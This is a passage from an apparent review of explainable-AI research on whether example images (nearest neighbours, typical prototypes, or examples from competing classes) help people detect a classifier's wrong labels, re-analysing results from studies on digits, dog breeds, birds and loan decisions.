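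Alqaraawi and colleagues ran a test of this kind with photographs. They asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a new picture, and paid a bonus for every correct prediction. For each new picture, participants saw 12 similar ones from the training set, with the network's result for each. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. People who saw only these examples predicted correctly 55.1% of the time. People who also had saliency maps (overlays that mark the parts of an image that most affected the network's result) predicted correctly 60.7% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time. Every participant saw examples, so the experiment does not show how much the examples helped, but it does show that people predicted poorly even with a dozen of them. QuickDraw players who feel they understand the system after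 seeing a few drawings of avocados may predict its results no better.

*Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against explaining AI by similar cases, gives a reason to expect this. Showing similar training items faithfully explains a classifier that looks up similar items and copies their label, but a neural network does not work that way. A player who looks at the avocados and concludes that the game compares each new sketch with old ones has become more confident in a false theory. In a passage that Dodge quotes, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) similarly say that examples failed to improve performance in their own study because examples give details about one decision and not the reasoning behind it.

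Dodge's argument is less damaging to the drawing game than it sounds, because a false theory of the mechanism can still produce good predictions. Someone who has noticed that most avocados have a stone can reasonably expect the network to struggle with a sketch that lacks one, whatever happens inside it. Seeing avocados helps the player predict whether the network will recognise a sketch, while seeing pears and potatoes helps predict what the network will call it if it doesn't. A researcher who tested only the first kind of prediction would favour normative examples, and one who tested only the second would probably favour comparative ones.

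Evidence from other tasks does not settle which kind of example would do better. Delaney and colleagues describe a study by Warren and colleagues that used a simulated app to judge whether people were fit to drive after drinking. Counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions for new cases more than causal explanations or no explanation did. The insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues found no such benefit. Still, Warren and colleagues' result shows that contrastive explanations can teach people something, so the weak effect of comparative examples on players' opinions in the drawing game does not prove that players learned nothing from them.

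### Perceived and actual capability

A higher rating of the recogniser is an improvement only if players had been underrating it. Suppose players who have just watched it fail think it would recognise 55 of the next 100 drawings, and normative examples raise this estimate to 68. Their error shrinks from 15 drawings to 2 if the true figure is 70, but grows from 10 to 23 if it is 45. Their ratings of the recogniser and their satisfaction with the explanation would be the same in both cases.

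Either case is plausible. Ford and colleagues mention research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people forgive automated systems very few errors. A player may therefore judge the network too harshly after one failure, and the avocados may restore a fair opinion by showing that the sketch was an odd one. But the avocados don't show how often the network fails. They would look just as convincing beside the mistakes of a much worse recogniser trained on the same data. An experiment could test whether examples bring perceived capability closer to the truth by asking players to estimate how many of the next ten drawings the network will recognise, and then counting.

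The same reasoning applies to the disappointing result for comparative examples. If the examples exposed a real limitation, a player who didn't raise the rating may have been right. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Once explanations revealed this, fewer people trusted the classifier, which was both the intended response and the correct one. An onion among the matches for an avocado is the same kind of evidence, but much weaker, because it shows one odd similarity and not a general flaw.

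The display that improved opinions after a failure showed the class that the player had been asked to draw. Decision support has no intended class, so a designer can't use that display in the cases where people most need help with an error. The drawing game also could not test whether people would accept a wrong label in decision support.

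## Do examples from the predicted class help people see a mistake?

When the system's label is wrong, examples of the predicted class can expose the mistake or make it look reasonable. Experiments with handwritten digits suggest that the effect depends partly on whether the system shows the examples closest to the input or the ones most typical of the class.

### Close examples of familiar digits

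In two experiments, Ford and colleagues showed people handwritten digits with a neural network's reading of each, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how correct the reading was. Some participants also saw three nearest neighbours, which were training digits with the label the network had given. The others saw no explanation. The researchers also varied how often the network was wrong, from 3% to 60% of the time in the first experiment and from 4% to 28% in the second.

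In the second experiment, as in the first, people rated the network's wrong readings as more correct when shown nearest neighbours (an average of 1.40, against 1.24 without them). Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, report three studies of this kind and write that examples led people to view errors as "less incorrect". The phrase fits, because even the first experiment's higher average, 1.82, is well below the midpoint of 3. People can read the digits themselves, so they know a 6 isn't a 0 whatever examples they see. They trusted the network less as it made more mistakes, starting at error rates of only 3% or 4%.

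Errors probably looked better because of how the system searches for neighbours. Each number in a digit's embedding has a weight for each class, and multiplying the number by its weight for the predicted class gives its contribution to that class's score. The search returns the training digits whose contributions are most like those of the input. As an invented example, suppose the system classifies a badly written 6 as a 0. Its embedding is (2, 3) and the weights for the class "0" are 0.5 and 2, so the contributions are 1 and 6. A cramped training 0 with contributions of 1.2 and 5.8 is a close match, so the system shows it rather than a neat round 0 with contributions of 4 and 9.

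The cramped 0 is a fair illustration of what the network did, since the network scored it as a 0 for nearly the same reasons it scored the 6 as one. But someone checking the label needs to know how unusual the 6 would be as a 0, and the search left out the ordinary 0s that would show this.

Viewers can have a good reason to give a wrong label a higher rating. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023), 163 people rated labels for everyday photographs, including 24 wrong labels. Each photograph came with one nearest neighbour, and for half of the wrong labels a box marked the matching part of the two pictures. One photograph showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier had labelled "lemon". A viewer who sees the box around the lemon can reasonably decide that the label is partly right.

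In one of the two sets of photographs, ratings of the ambiguous errors averaged 3.04 with the box and 2.83 without it. This is weak evidence because the researchers separated the ambiguous photographs from the others after seeing the ratings, and their one-tailed p-value of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.07 in the usual two-tailed test. Everyone saw a neighbour, so the experiment measured the effect of the box, not the example.

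Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect on decisions in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, which compared three styles of explanation for AI predictions about handwritten digits and written reviews. Inductive explanations, which use particular cases to support a general conclusion, led users to over-rely on the AI in both domains and were the most persuasive style even when the AI was wrong.

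### A script that people could not read

Most people who need help with a decision can't check the AI's label as easily as they can check a digit. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, therefore gave 96 English speakers the same kind of task in two scripts, Arabic numerals and Kannada. Each participant judged 21 items per script, 9 of them mislabelled. Before starting each script, they saw the average image of every class with its name, and every item came with three nearest neighbours.

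Wrong labels received an average rating of 2.15 for the familiar digits and 3.15 for the Kannada ones, the latter slightly on the "correct" side of the scale. The average for right labels fell from 4.80 for the familiar digits to 4.26 for Kannada. Counting a rating of 1 or 2 as a rejection, people identified 77% of the errors in the familiar script but only 43% in Kannada. The published counts for right labels leave out the undecided ratings of 3. If the figures for wrong labels do too, then people who gave a rating other than 3 accepted 57% of the wrong Kannada labels, and random guessing would have caught more errors.

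Participants spent about 15.4 seconds on a wrong label in either script, so lack of effort does not explain why they missed the mistakes. On average, they rated the helpfulness of the examples at 3.71 out of 5 beside wrong Kannada labels and 3.49 beside wrong labels in the familiar script, although Ford and Keane report no separate test of that difference. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts.

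The paper concludes that examples did not make people better at finding errors in the unfamiliar script. The design can't support that conclusion, because everyone saw examples. People might have caught fewer errors without them, or more. The experiment does show that even with three close neighbours to look at, people new to the script were much worse at finding errors than people who could read it.

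*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) also deals with familiarity, though in a different task. Participants predicted which of two classes, such as barn or flagpole, an AI would choose for a photograph. Without explanations, they expected the AI to agree with them. Whole example pictures helped them foresee its correct answers for unfamiliar categories. Heatmaps, which mark the important parts of a picture, helped them foresee its errors, but only in familiar categories. So the examples were little help to someone trying to spot the AI's mistakes.

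### Choosing typical examples

For their 2025 experiment, Ford and Keane kept the Kannada script and changed the examples. They drew on a finding by Delaney and colleagues that people who edit a misclassified image to explain the error often change it more than necessary and bring it closer to a typical member of the class. Their method, Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection, has six steps:

1. For each class, a program called LIME takes 1,000 training images, hides different patches of each one and records which patches most affect the classifier's answer.
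2. The method pools these patches and keeps the ones that recur in much the same place.
3. A second program, SAGE, neutralises each remaining patch across images of the class and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. The method discards patches that make little difference.
4. It sorts the rest into seven groups by shape, keeps the most important patch from each group and drops any that largely duplicate another.
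5. It builds a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all the training images.
6. It computes a loss for each candidate example and shows the three candidates with the lowest loss.

The loss for a candidate N from the predicted class c is

L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mⁱ ⊙ (N − P_c)‖²

Here P_c is the prototype, and N − P_c is the difference between candidate and prototype at every pixel. Each Mⁱ is a mask that is 1 inside one of the important patches and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so differences outside the patch become zero. The double bars with the exponent mean squaring the remaining differences and adding them up, and the sum runs over up to seven masks. The constant ρ was 1 in the experiment and does not affect the ranking.

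An invented example with four-pixel images shows what the masks do. Ink is 1, blank paper is 0, and the prototype is (0, 1, 1, 0). One mask includes the second and third pixels, and another includes only the third. Candidate A, (0, 1, 0, 0), lacks ink at the third pixel, which both masks include, so its loss is 1 + 1 = 2. Candidate B, (1, 1, 1, 1), has stray ink at both ends, which neither mask includes, so its loss is 0. The method ranks B above A, although B differs from the prototype at two pixels and A at only one. An example can therefore count as typical even if it looks untidy, as long as it is normal in the places the classifier relies on.

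The paper gives two different descriptions of which images are ranked. In one passage, the method ranks every training image of the class, so the same three images would appear whenever that class came up. In another, it re-ranks images already retrieved by a nearest-neighbour search, so the examples would still somewhat resemble the input.

### What changed for the viewer

Ford and Keane randomly assigned 98 people to see three ordinary nearest neighbours or three examples chosen by the new method. Each person judged 36 Kannada digits, half of which had wrong labels. The digits came from six classes that the network often confused with one another, so the errors were not especially easy to spot.

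| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Labels judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per item | 15.68 | 12.93 |

The drop of 0.34 for wrong labels is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. More importantly, ratings of right labels hardly changed. If typical examples had made people suspicious of every label, both ratings would have fallen. The interaction between the type of example and the correctness of the label was significant (p = 0.003), so the new examples affected the two kinds of label differently.

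A gain of five percentage points over 36 items is only 1.8 more correct judgements per person. The paper does not report how much of that gain came from right labels and how much from wrong ones. If it all came from the 18 wrong labels, as the ratings suggest, the share of errors people caught rose by about 10 percentage points.

People were also 2.75 seconds faster per item with typical examples. One likely reason is that a clear mismatch takes less time to see than a subtle one. But if the method did rank the whole class, participants saw each trio of pictures about six times on average, and familiarity may have made them faster. Repetition could also have taught them what each digit normally looks like, which would account for part of the improvement in judgement.

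The participants did not seem to notice that one kind of example served them better. For wrong labels, they rated helpfulness at 3.27 with nearest neighbours and 3.11 with typical examples. The type of example did not significantly affect these ratings, trust (p = 0.153) or satisfaction (p = 0.993). A study that measured only self-reported understanding, as the drawing game did, could have missed the benefit. Ford and Keane suggest that the lack of change in trust may even be an advantage, since people judged the labels better without trusting the system more in a field they did not know.

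Like the 2022 study, this one had no group without examples, so the gap between 2.83 and 2.49 could mean that typical examples help people see errors, that close ones make errors harder to see, or both. The experiments with familiar digits make it plausible that close examples do some harm, but the readers in those experiments knew the right answer. The method also depends on neat digits centred on a blank background. A pixel-by-pixel median of 500 photographs of birds in different poses would be a blur, so a system for photographs would need another way to find the centre of a class.

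A little evidence comes from photographs of animals. *CoProNN* (2024) describes a method that explains a species label with prototypes of visual concepts. Participants judged ten labels, two of which were wrong. They accepted 23.53% of the wrong labels with the explanations and 29.27% without them. The difference is only 0.12 wrong labels per person, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the paper's claim that the explanations enable users to identify wrong predictions is too strong.

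### When the wrong class looks like the right one

People may notice an error when shown typical examples of the predicted class but miss it when shown the closest ones, though this should depend on how far apart the two classes are. Suppose pictures differ along a single line, and members of a class lie within 4 units of its centre. The predicted class is centred at 0, the true class at 10, and the input is at 6. The closest member of the predicted class may be at 4, only 2 units from the input, which looks like a good match. The typical member, at 0, is 6 units from the input. No member of the class is that far from the centre, so a viewer has good reason to object to the prediction.

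If the true class is instead centred at 3 and the input is at 2, the typical member of the predicted class is 2 units from the input, well within the normal variation of the class. However carefully the system chose this example, it gives the viewer no reason to reject the label.

Dog breeds are a real case of this kind. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 people an accept-or-reject task. About half judged photographs of 1,000 everyday categories from the ImageNet collection, and the others judged 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it. One group also saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, while others saw heatmaps or nothing more. For ordinary, unaltered photographs, the results with and without the neighbours were:

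| | Confidence only | With three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday categories: wrong labels rejected | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Everyday categories: right labels accepted | 85.6% | 89.3% |
| Dog breeds: wrong labels rejected | 41.7% | 33.0% |
| Dog breeds: right labels accepted | 75.1% | 79.6% |

With dogs, the neighbours made people more willing to accept any label, right or wrong, and people accepted two in three of the wrong ones. With everyday categories, people seem to have become slightly better at both accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones. If the three kinds of photograph in the experiment came up equally often, each percentage for wrong labels is based on roughly 300 judgements. In that case, the 2.5-point gain for everyday categories could easily be due to chance, but the 8.7-point loss for dogs probably isn't.

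The photographs help explain the contrast. In one, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Even the lorikeets closest to it had a distinct blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the examples made the error visible. For the dogs, the nearest neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen mention a mountain dog and a Gordon setter, which few people without an interest in dogs could tell apart.

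Close examples expose a mistake when the predicted class contains nothing that looks much like the input. This may have happened with the plates of food in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, since even the best match among sweet potato fries is a poor match for churros. Close examples can conceal a mistake when the class is large or varied enough to include a look-alike, because a nearest-neighbour search is designed to find it.

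The classifier's confidence also affected how often people caught its mistakes. When it gave a wrong everyday label with a confidence below 30%, people who saw nearest neighbours rejected 88.6% of the labels, compared with 78.6% for people who saw only the confidence score. When it gave a wrong breed with a confidence of at least 80%, the rates were 18.8% with nearest neighbours and 25.9% with only the score. Designers would most like people to catch these high-confidence errors, but people missed most of them with either display.

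Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen did not directly test whether typical examples would have helped the dog owners, but before every question they showed all participants a short definition of the predicted class and three random training pictures of it. The classifier had labelled each picture correctly with at least 90% confidence, so these were clear specimens, although they were not chosen for being typical and did not depend on the input. People who then saw only the confidence score still rejected fewer than half of the wrong breeds. Clear pictures of the predicted breed evidently aren't enough when the true breed looks nearly the same, although they might have helped more beside the input than on an earlier screen.

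Examples described as prototypes may not expose a mistake either. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, studied bird classifiers that compare regions of a photograph with small patches from training pictures. The patches serve as representatives of a species, and the model finds the region of the photograph that best matches each one, so the viewer again sees resemblances. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, but that figure combines these explanations with heatmaps, so it doesn't measure the effect of prototypes alone. Kim and colleagues did find that people and the prototype-based models differed on which patches were similar.

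Close examples can still be useful in practice. In Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's experiment, people who saw them would have judged 82.9% of dog labels correctly with the mix of photographs found in the full collection. This was higher than for any other display tested, and higher than the 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the confidence was at least 50%. In that mix, 71% of the photographs had a correct label with high confidence, and close examples raised acceptance of these labels from 86.7% to 97.5%. This added almost 8 points to overall accuracy, which outweighed the extra wrong labels people accepted. Close examples therefore suit a designer who measures only overall accuracy, but not one whose users are there to catch the classifier's mistakes.

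Expert users may also benefit more from close examples. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 16 readers in which similar past cases improved accuracy, particularly among specialists, without making them complacent. Specialists already know which small differences separate one diagnosis from another, so a close case gives them something specific to check. A person without that knowledge would also need to see the other class, which a display limited to the predicted class leaves out.

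## Do examples from competing classes stop people accepting wrong labels?

Examples from competing classes help to some extent. In an experiment with photographs of birds, people who saw one bird from each of the five most likely species rejected 49% of the classifier's wrong labels, while people who saw five birds from the predicted species rejected only 22%. But people who saw the mixed examples also rejected more of the correct labels, so the examples may have improved their judgment or only made them more suspicious.

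### How many wrong labels people accept without competitors

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), people who saw only examples of the predicted species accepted 66.8% of wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues introduce their later experiment by giving this rate as 81.5%, which is actually the share of all labels, right and wrong, that people accepted. The correct rate is still high, but any drop that could be attributed to examples from competing classes is smaller when measured from 66.8% than from 81.5%.

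In the 2022 study, 355 lay people judged bird labels online, about 60 for each of six displays. To qualify, they had to judge five practice photographs without a single error. Each then judged 30 photographs, drawn from equal numbers of right and wrong labels. Before every photograph, all participants saw six pictures of the predicted species, and with the photograph they saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Four of the displays compare as follows:

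| Shown with the label and confidence | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 41.2% | 89.9% |
| Up to five nearest neighbours from the predicted species | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| Five neighbours chosen by matching patches, with the patches marked | 53.5% | 86.0% |
| Neighbours chosen the same way, without the marks | 38.8% | 92.7% |

Three of these figures (96.3%, 38.8% and 92.7%) come from a calculation. When right and wrong labels are equally common, the percentage of right labels accepted equals overall accuracy plus overall acceptance minus 50. For the nearest neighbours, that is 64.75 + 81.53 − 50 = 96.28.

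People who saw ordinary nearest neighbours accepted more labels of every kind, much as they did for dog breeds in Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's experiment. The third row is more surprising, because people rejected more than half of the wrong labels even though that display contains no competitors either. Its classifier divides the photograph into small patches, finds the corresponding patch in each training picture and draws boxes around the five best matches. When the classifier labelled a bird of the genus Sayornis as an olive-sided flycatcher, all four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw marked patches rejected it.

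Removing the boxes eliminated most of the improvement, so they probably mattered more than the choice of pictures. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that people lost confidence in a label when a box marked background instead of the bird. A display can therefore reduce over-reliance without showing a second class. But the comparison is rough, because the displays used different photographs and, in most cases, different classifiers.

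The same study also tested people on everyday objects and animals, and they did worse with ordinary neighbours than with no examples. People without examples judged 81.6% of the labels correctly, against 75.8% for people with neighbours. By the same calculation as before, people without examples rejected about 71% of the wrong labels, and people with neighbours about 56%. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had found a slight benefit from neighbours for such photographs. The results may differ because the studies used different sets of photographs.

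### One species or five

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the single-species display showed the five nearest neighbours from the predicted species, and the mixed-class display showed the nearest neighbour from each of the five most probable species.

The researchers drew 300 correctly labelled and 300 wrongly labelled photographs from a standard collection covering 200 bird species. They recruited 60 lay volunteers from their own institution and gave each of them 30 of these photographs at random. The instructions introduced the classifier as Sam, a robot trained to recognise birds, and suggested comparing the photograph with the five birds in the explanation. For each photograph, the participant answered a yes-or-no question such as "Is this bird a Painted Bunting?"

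| | Five birds from the predicted species | One bird from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| All labels judged correctly | 54.55% | 64.58% |

At these rates, a participant with 15 wrong and 15 right labels would catch 3.3 mistakes on average with the single-species display and 7.4 with the mixed-class one. They would also reject more right labels with the mixed-class display, 3.0 instead of 1.4. Catching the extra mistakes is worth the extra wrong rejections when half the labels are wrong, but less so when the classifier is usually right.

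The paper gives no significance tests, but we can estimate standard errors from the standard deviations it gives. The 27-point difference for wrong labels is about 6.4 standard errors and the 11-point difference for right labels is about 3.6, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

Still, people with the single-species display did little better than if they had accepted every label, and those with the mixed-class display accepted half of the wrong ones. One reason may be that these mistakes were unusually hard to spot, since the labels came from the improved system, in which a second network reorders the classifier's guesses. This comparator judges whether two photographs show the same species. For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the classifier gave 57% to indigo bunting, 24% to blue grosbeak and 16% to lazuli bunting. The comparator compared the photograph with its nearest neighbour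 from each of these species and scored the three pairs 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0, 0.09 and 0.16, which moves lazuli bunting to the top.

The comparator thus compares images much as a careful viewer of a mixed-class display would, and it had already corrected the mistakes that this kind of comparison exposes most easily. The 300 wrong labels in the experiment were errors that this network, trained on thousands of bird photographs, had failed to correct or had introduced. Lay people had to find them using much the same pictures. A system without such a comparator would leave easier mistakes for its users, and examples from competing classes might help them more.

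### Better judgement or more doubt

Rejecting more wrong labels doesn't by itself show better judgment. Someone who tossed a coin for each photograph would reject half of the wrong labels, slightly more than people with the mixed-class display did. But they would also reject half of the right labels, while people with that display rejected only a fifth.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes between a viewer's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones and their general willingness to accept labels. It assumes that each photograph gives the viewer an impression of how well the label fits. These impressions vary, but their average is higher for right labels than for wrong ones. The viewer accepts a label whenever the impression is above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.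 Bias is the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two averages. A viewer whose threshold is below the midpoint is biased towards accepting.

Both can be calculated from the published rates. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. Then:

d′ = z(right labels accepted) − z(wrong labels accepted)

bias towards accepting = ½ × [z(right labels accepted) + z(wrong labels accepted)]

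| | Single-species display | Mixed-class display |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% (z = 1.34) | 79.78% (z = 0.83) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.72% (z = 0.76) | 50.69% (z = 0.02) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Bias towards accepting | 1.05 | 0.43 |

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, people with the mixed-class display were both more suspicious and better at telling right labels from wrong. If people with the single-species display had kept their sensitivity of 0.58 but become suspicious enough to accept only 79.78% of the right labels, they would have rejected about 40% of the wrong ones. Suspicion therefore accounts for roughly 18 points of the 27-point gain, and better judgement for roughly 9.

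Suspicion alone would not have produced the higher accuracy either. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, a viewer with a sensitivity of 0.58 can judge at most 61.4% correctly, even with the best threshold for accepting a label. People with the mixed-class display averaged 64.5% on the same basis.

The change in bias is more certain than the gain in sensitivity. Going by the published standard deviations, the change in bias is at least five standard errors. The gain in sensitivity is between 1.4 and 2 standard errors, depending on how strongly people who accept more right labels also tend to accept more wrong ones. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. There is therefore good evidence that the mixed-class display made people more suspicious. It probably also made them better at telling right labels from wrong ones, but this is unproven. The calculation assumes that impressions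 vary equally for right and wrong labels, which nobody has checked for these photographs.

A designer who only wants people to be more suspicious could print a warning that the system is often wrong, which is easier than finding and displaying pictures of four more species. But a warning contains no information about the particular bird, so it can't help people tell which labels are wrong. The extra pictures are justified only if they improve people's sensitivity to wrong labels.

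The same calculation suggests that ordinary nearest neighbours, which are examples of the predicted species, did not make people in the 2022 study worse at telling right labels from wrong. Sensitivity was 1.05 without examples, 1.35 with ordinary neighbours and 1.17 with marked patches, while the bias towards accepting was 0.75, 1.11 and 0.50. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen write that nearest neighbours tend to fool users into trusting wrong decisions, but on these figures people with ordinary neighbours accepted too many labels of both kinds. The value of 1.35 is uncertain because it depends on an acceptance rate close to 100%. If people had accepted 94% of the right labels instead of 96.3%, it would have been 1.12, which is still above the value without examples.

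### How far to trust the bird experiment

The reported 10-point gain in overall accuracy is partly due to chance differences in which photographs people received. Labels were wrong in 53% of judgements with the single-species display (525 of 990) but 50% with the mixed-class one (404 of 810), and a group that accepts nearly every label is less accurate when more of the labels are wrong. If right and wrong labels count equally, accuracy is 56.6% with the single-species display and 64.5% with the mixed-class one. The gap is then 7.9 points, which is still about three standard errors.

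A bigger concern is that participants may not have been randomly assigned to the two displays. Nguyen and colleagues report recruiting 33 people for one test and 27 for the other, and they do not mention random assignment. If the volunteers for the mixed-class display knew more about birds or were warier of AI, the result would look like an effect of the display. The researchers also did not screen out careless participants, and they dropped anyone who did not finish all 30 photographs. A difference between the groups would have to be very large to produce the 27-point difference in rejected mistakes, but a modest one could produce the difference in sensitivity.

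The appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but 33 and 27 must be right, because the groups made 990 and 810 judgements, which are 30 times those numbers. The researchers say they hid confidence scores, but they may mean only those for the five pictures, since the sample screens for both displays show the confidence in the predicted label. That score therefore probably did not cause the difference between the displays, but it could have affected how closely people looked at the pictures. Someone who reads that Sam is 100% sure of an indigo bunting may not look closely at the other four birds.

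The experiment also had no group without examples, so it shows that the mixed-class display led to less over-reliance than the single-species one, but not that either is better than a bare label. The 2022 study gives some reason to doubt that they are, because its participants without examples judged 65.5% of bird labels correctly, about the same as people with the mixed-class display in this experiment. But the 2022 participants had passed a screening test, seen six pictures of the predicted species beforehand and judged a different classifier's mistakes, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The competitors may also mainly have undone the harm done by five look-alikes, in which case removing the look-alikes would have worked as well.

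The results also don't separate mistakes where the true species was on the screen from mistakes where it was missing. The true species was not among the candidates for at least 12% of the improved system's mistakes. If people caught those mistakes as often as the others, the competitors must have worked by reminding them that similar birds exist. If people caught them far less often, seeing the right answer must have helped. Researchers could check this using the recorded judgements, without a new experiment.

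### Tests with other material

Nguyen and colleagues also tried their re-ranking system on cars and dogs, but they tested people only on birds. Studies with other material make a similar comparison but not the same one, usually because their examples could come from any class.

Naming a competitor without showing examples of it may not be enough to stop people accepting wrong labels. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test in which people saw an AI model's two candidate answers. The analysis covers 122 items on which the model had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Compared with a baseline condition, seeing the two candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had right. On the items it had wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.213). In the bird experiment,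 by contrast, the mixed-class display improved accuracy only on the wrong labels. The two results are compatible, because the bird experiment compared two displays of pictures and this test used none, but they suggest that a list of alternatives works differently from a set of examples to compare.

The loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, is closer because two of its displays looked almost alike. Its 288 participants accepted or rejected loan applications with one of six kinds of assistance, ranging from none to an AI prediction with an explanation. One explanation showed the three most similar past applicants, with the AI's prediction for each. Another showed three counterfactual applicants, which a program generated by changing the current applicant's details until the AI's decision flipped. Both displays highlighted the details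 that differed from the current application.

All three counterfactual applicants had the opposite outcome, so they resemble a comparative display, though they were invented. The similar applicants could have either outcome, so all three might share the predicted outcome for one application and be mixed for the next. The study therefore does not test normative against comparative examples, but it does show what happened when every example had the opposite outcome.

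Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it. The AI was right about five of the second eight and wrong about three. In the five groups that saw its predictions, people's decisions matched the wrong ones about 77% of the time. The planned analysis found no significant differences in accuracy between the kinds of assistance. Counterfactual applicants came closest to significance, with p = 0.0149 against a threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

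When an unplanned analysis separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, the counterfactual applicants had measurable effects but the similar applicants did not. The published figures leave some room for interpretation about whether counterfactuals reduced over-reliance. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, and a second term lowered them by 0.84 when the AI was right. If wrong predictions are the baseline of that model, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and did almost nothing when it was right. That would agree with the results of the bird study. The paper's abstract instead emphasises that people relied more on correct predictions. Each person saw three wrong predictions and several of the tests were unplanned, so both interpretations are only hypotheses for another study.

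*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Wang and Yin that always showed two examples the AI had classified correctly, one from the predicted class and one from a different class. Wang and Yin found no evidence that these pairs improved decisions more than lists of important features did. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the examples were not very similar to the case in question. They also point out that showing only examples the AI got right can't reveal that it tends to fail on similar cases.

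Their own experiment included cases the AI got wrong. They asked 26 people, most experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while judging either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions an online biography described. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI's help. The help came with feature weights for eight cases and examples for the other eight. The examples were the two nearest neighbours from the training set, whatever their class, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

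| Judged correctly | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with AI and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Examples kept the AI's wrong answers from lowering people's accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people with examples did about as well as they had alone, while people with feature weights did worse. Participants must have done more than copy the nearest neighbour's true answer, since that would have been right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for biographies.

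The published counts cover 78 judgements in which the AI was wrong and the person saw examples. People overrode the AI in 20 of the 23 cases where it had also been wrong about both neighbours, but in only 5 of the 22 where it had been wrong about one and 9 of the 33 where it had been right about both. In this experiment, whenever the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the case itself.

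Those two examples that the AI got wrong often also came from a competing class. Suppose the AI predicts a high income for a person and for both neighbours, but both neighbours earn less than $50,000. The participant then sees two similar people from the other class and learns that the AI misjudged them. One participant overruled the prediction "teacher" because the biography resembled those of two professors, which also mentioned sophisticated art venues. For others, seeing that the AI had failed twice was enough, and they felt it confirmed what they already thought. The bird display showed people resemblances to other classes but not the classifier's mistakes, since it never showed how the classifier had labelled the training pictures.

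## What makes a contrasting example useful?

A contrasting example is useful when it shows a difference that the viewer can see and that holds for the two classes in general. Even a carefully chosen example can fail to meet both conditions. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who saw random examples told butterflies from moths correctly 77.5% of the time. When they saw the nearest example of each class, they were correct 95.3% of the time with one embedding but only 60.5% with another.

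### What people learn from each comparison

Several drawings of avocados show what avocados have in common, such as a rounded base and a stone in the middle. They don't show which of these features distinguish avocados from similar objects. Adding a drawing of a similar pear shows that the stone distinguishes the avocado from the pear, since both have a rounded base.

Research on how people learn categories gives this idea some support. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, taught students the styles of 12 landscape painters. The students saw six paintings by each artist, for three seconds each, with the artist's surname underneath. Kornell and Bjork grouped some artists' paintings in a row and mixed the others together. The students then saw new paintings and picked the artist from the 12 names, so a guess would be right about 8% of the time. Grouping makes it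 easier to notice what one artist's paintings have in common, and the researchers expected it to win. Instead, mixing won clearly in the first quarter of the test, before feedback on the answers could teach the students much:

| Design | Students | Correct after mixed study | Correct after grouped study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each student saw half the artists mixed and half grouped | 120 | 61% | 35% |
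| Each student saw every artist the same way | 72 | 59% | 36% |

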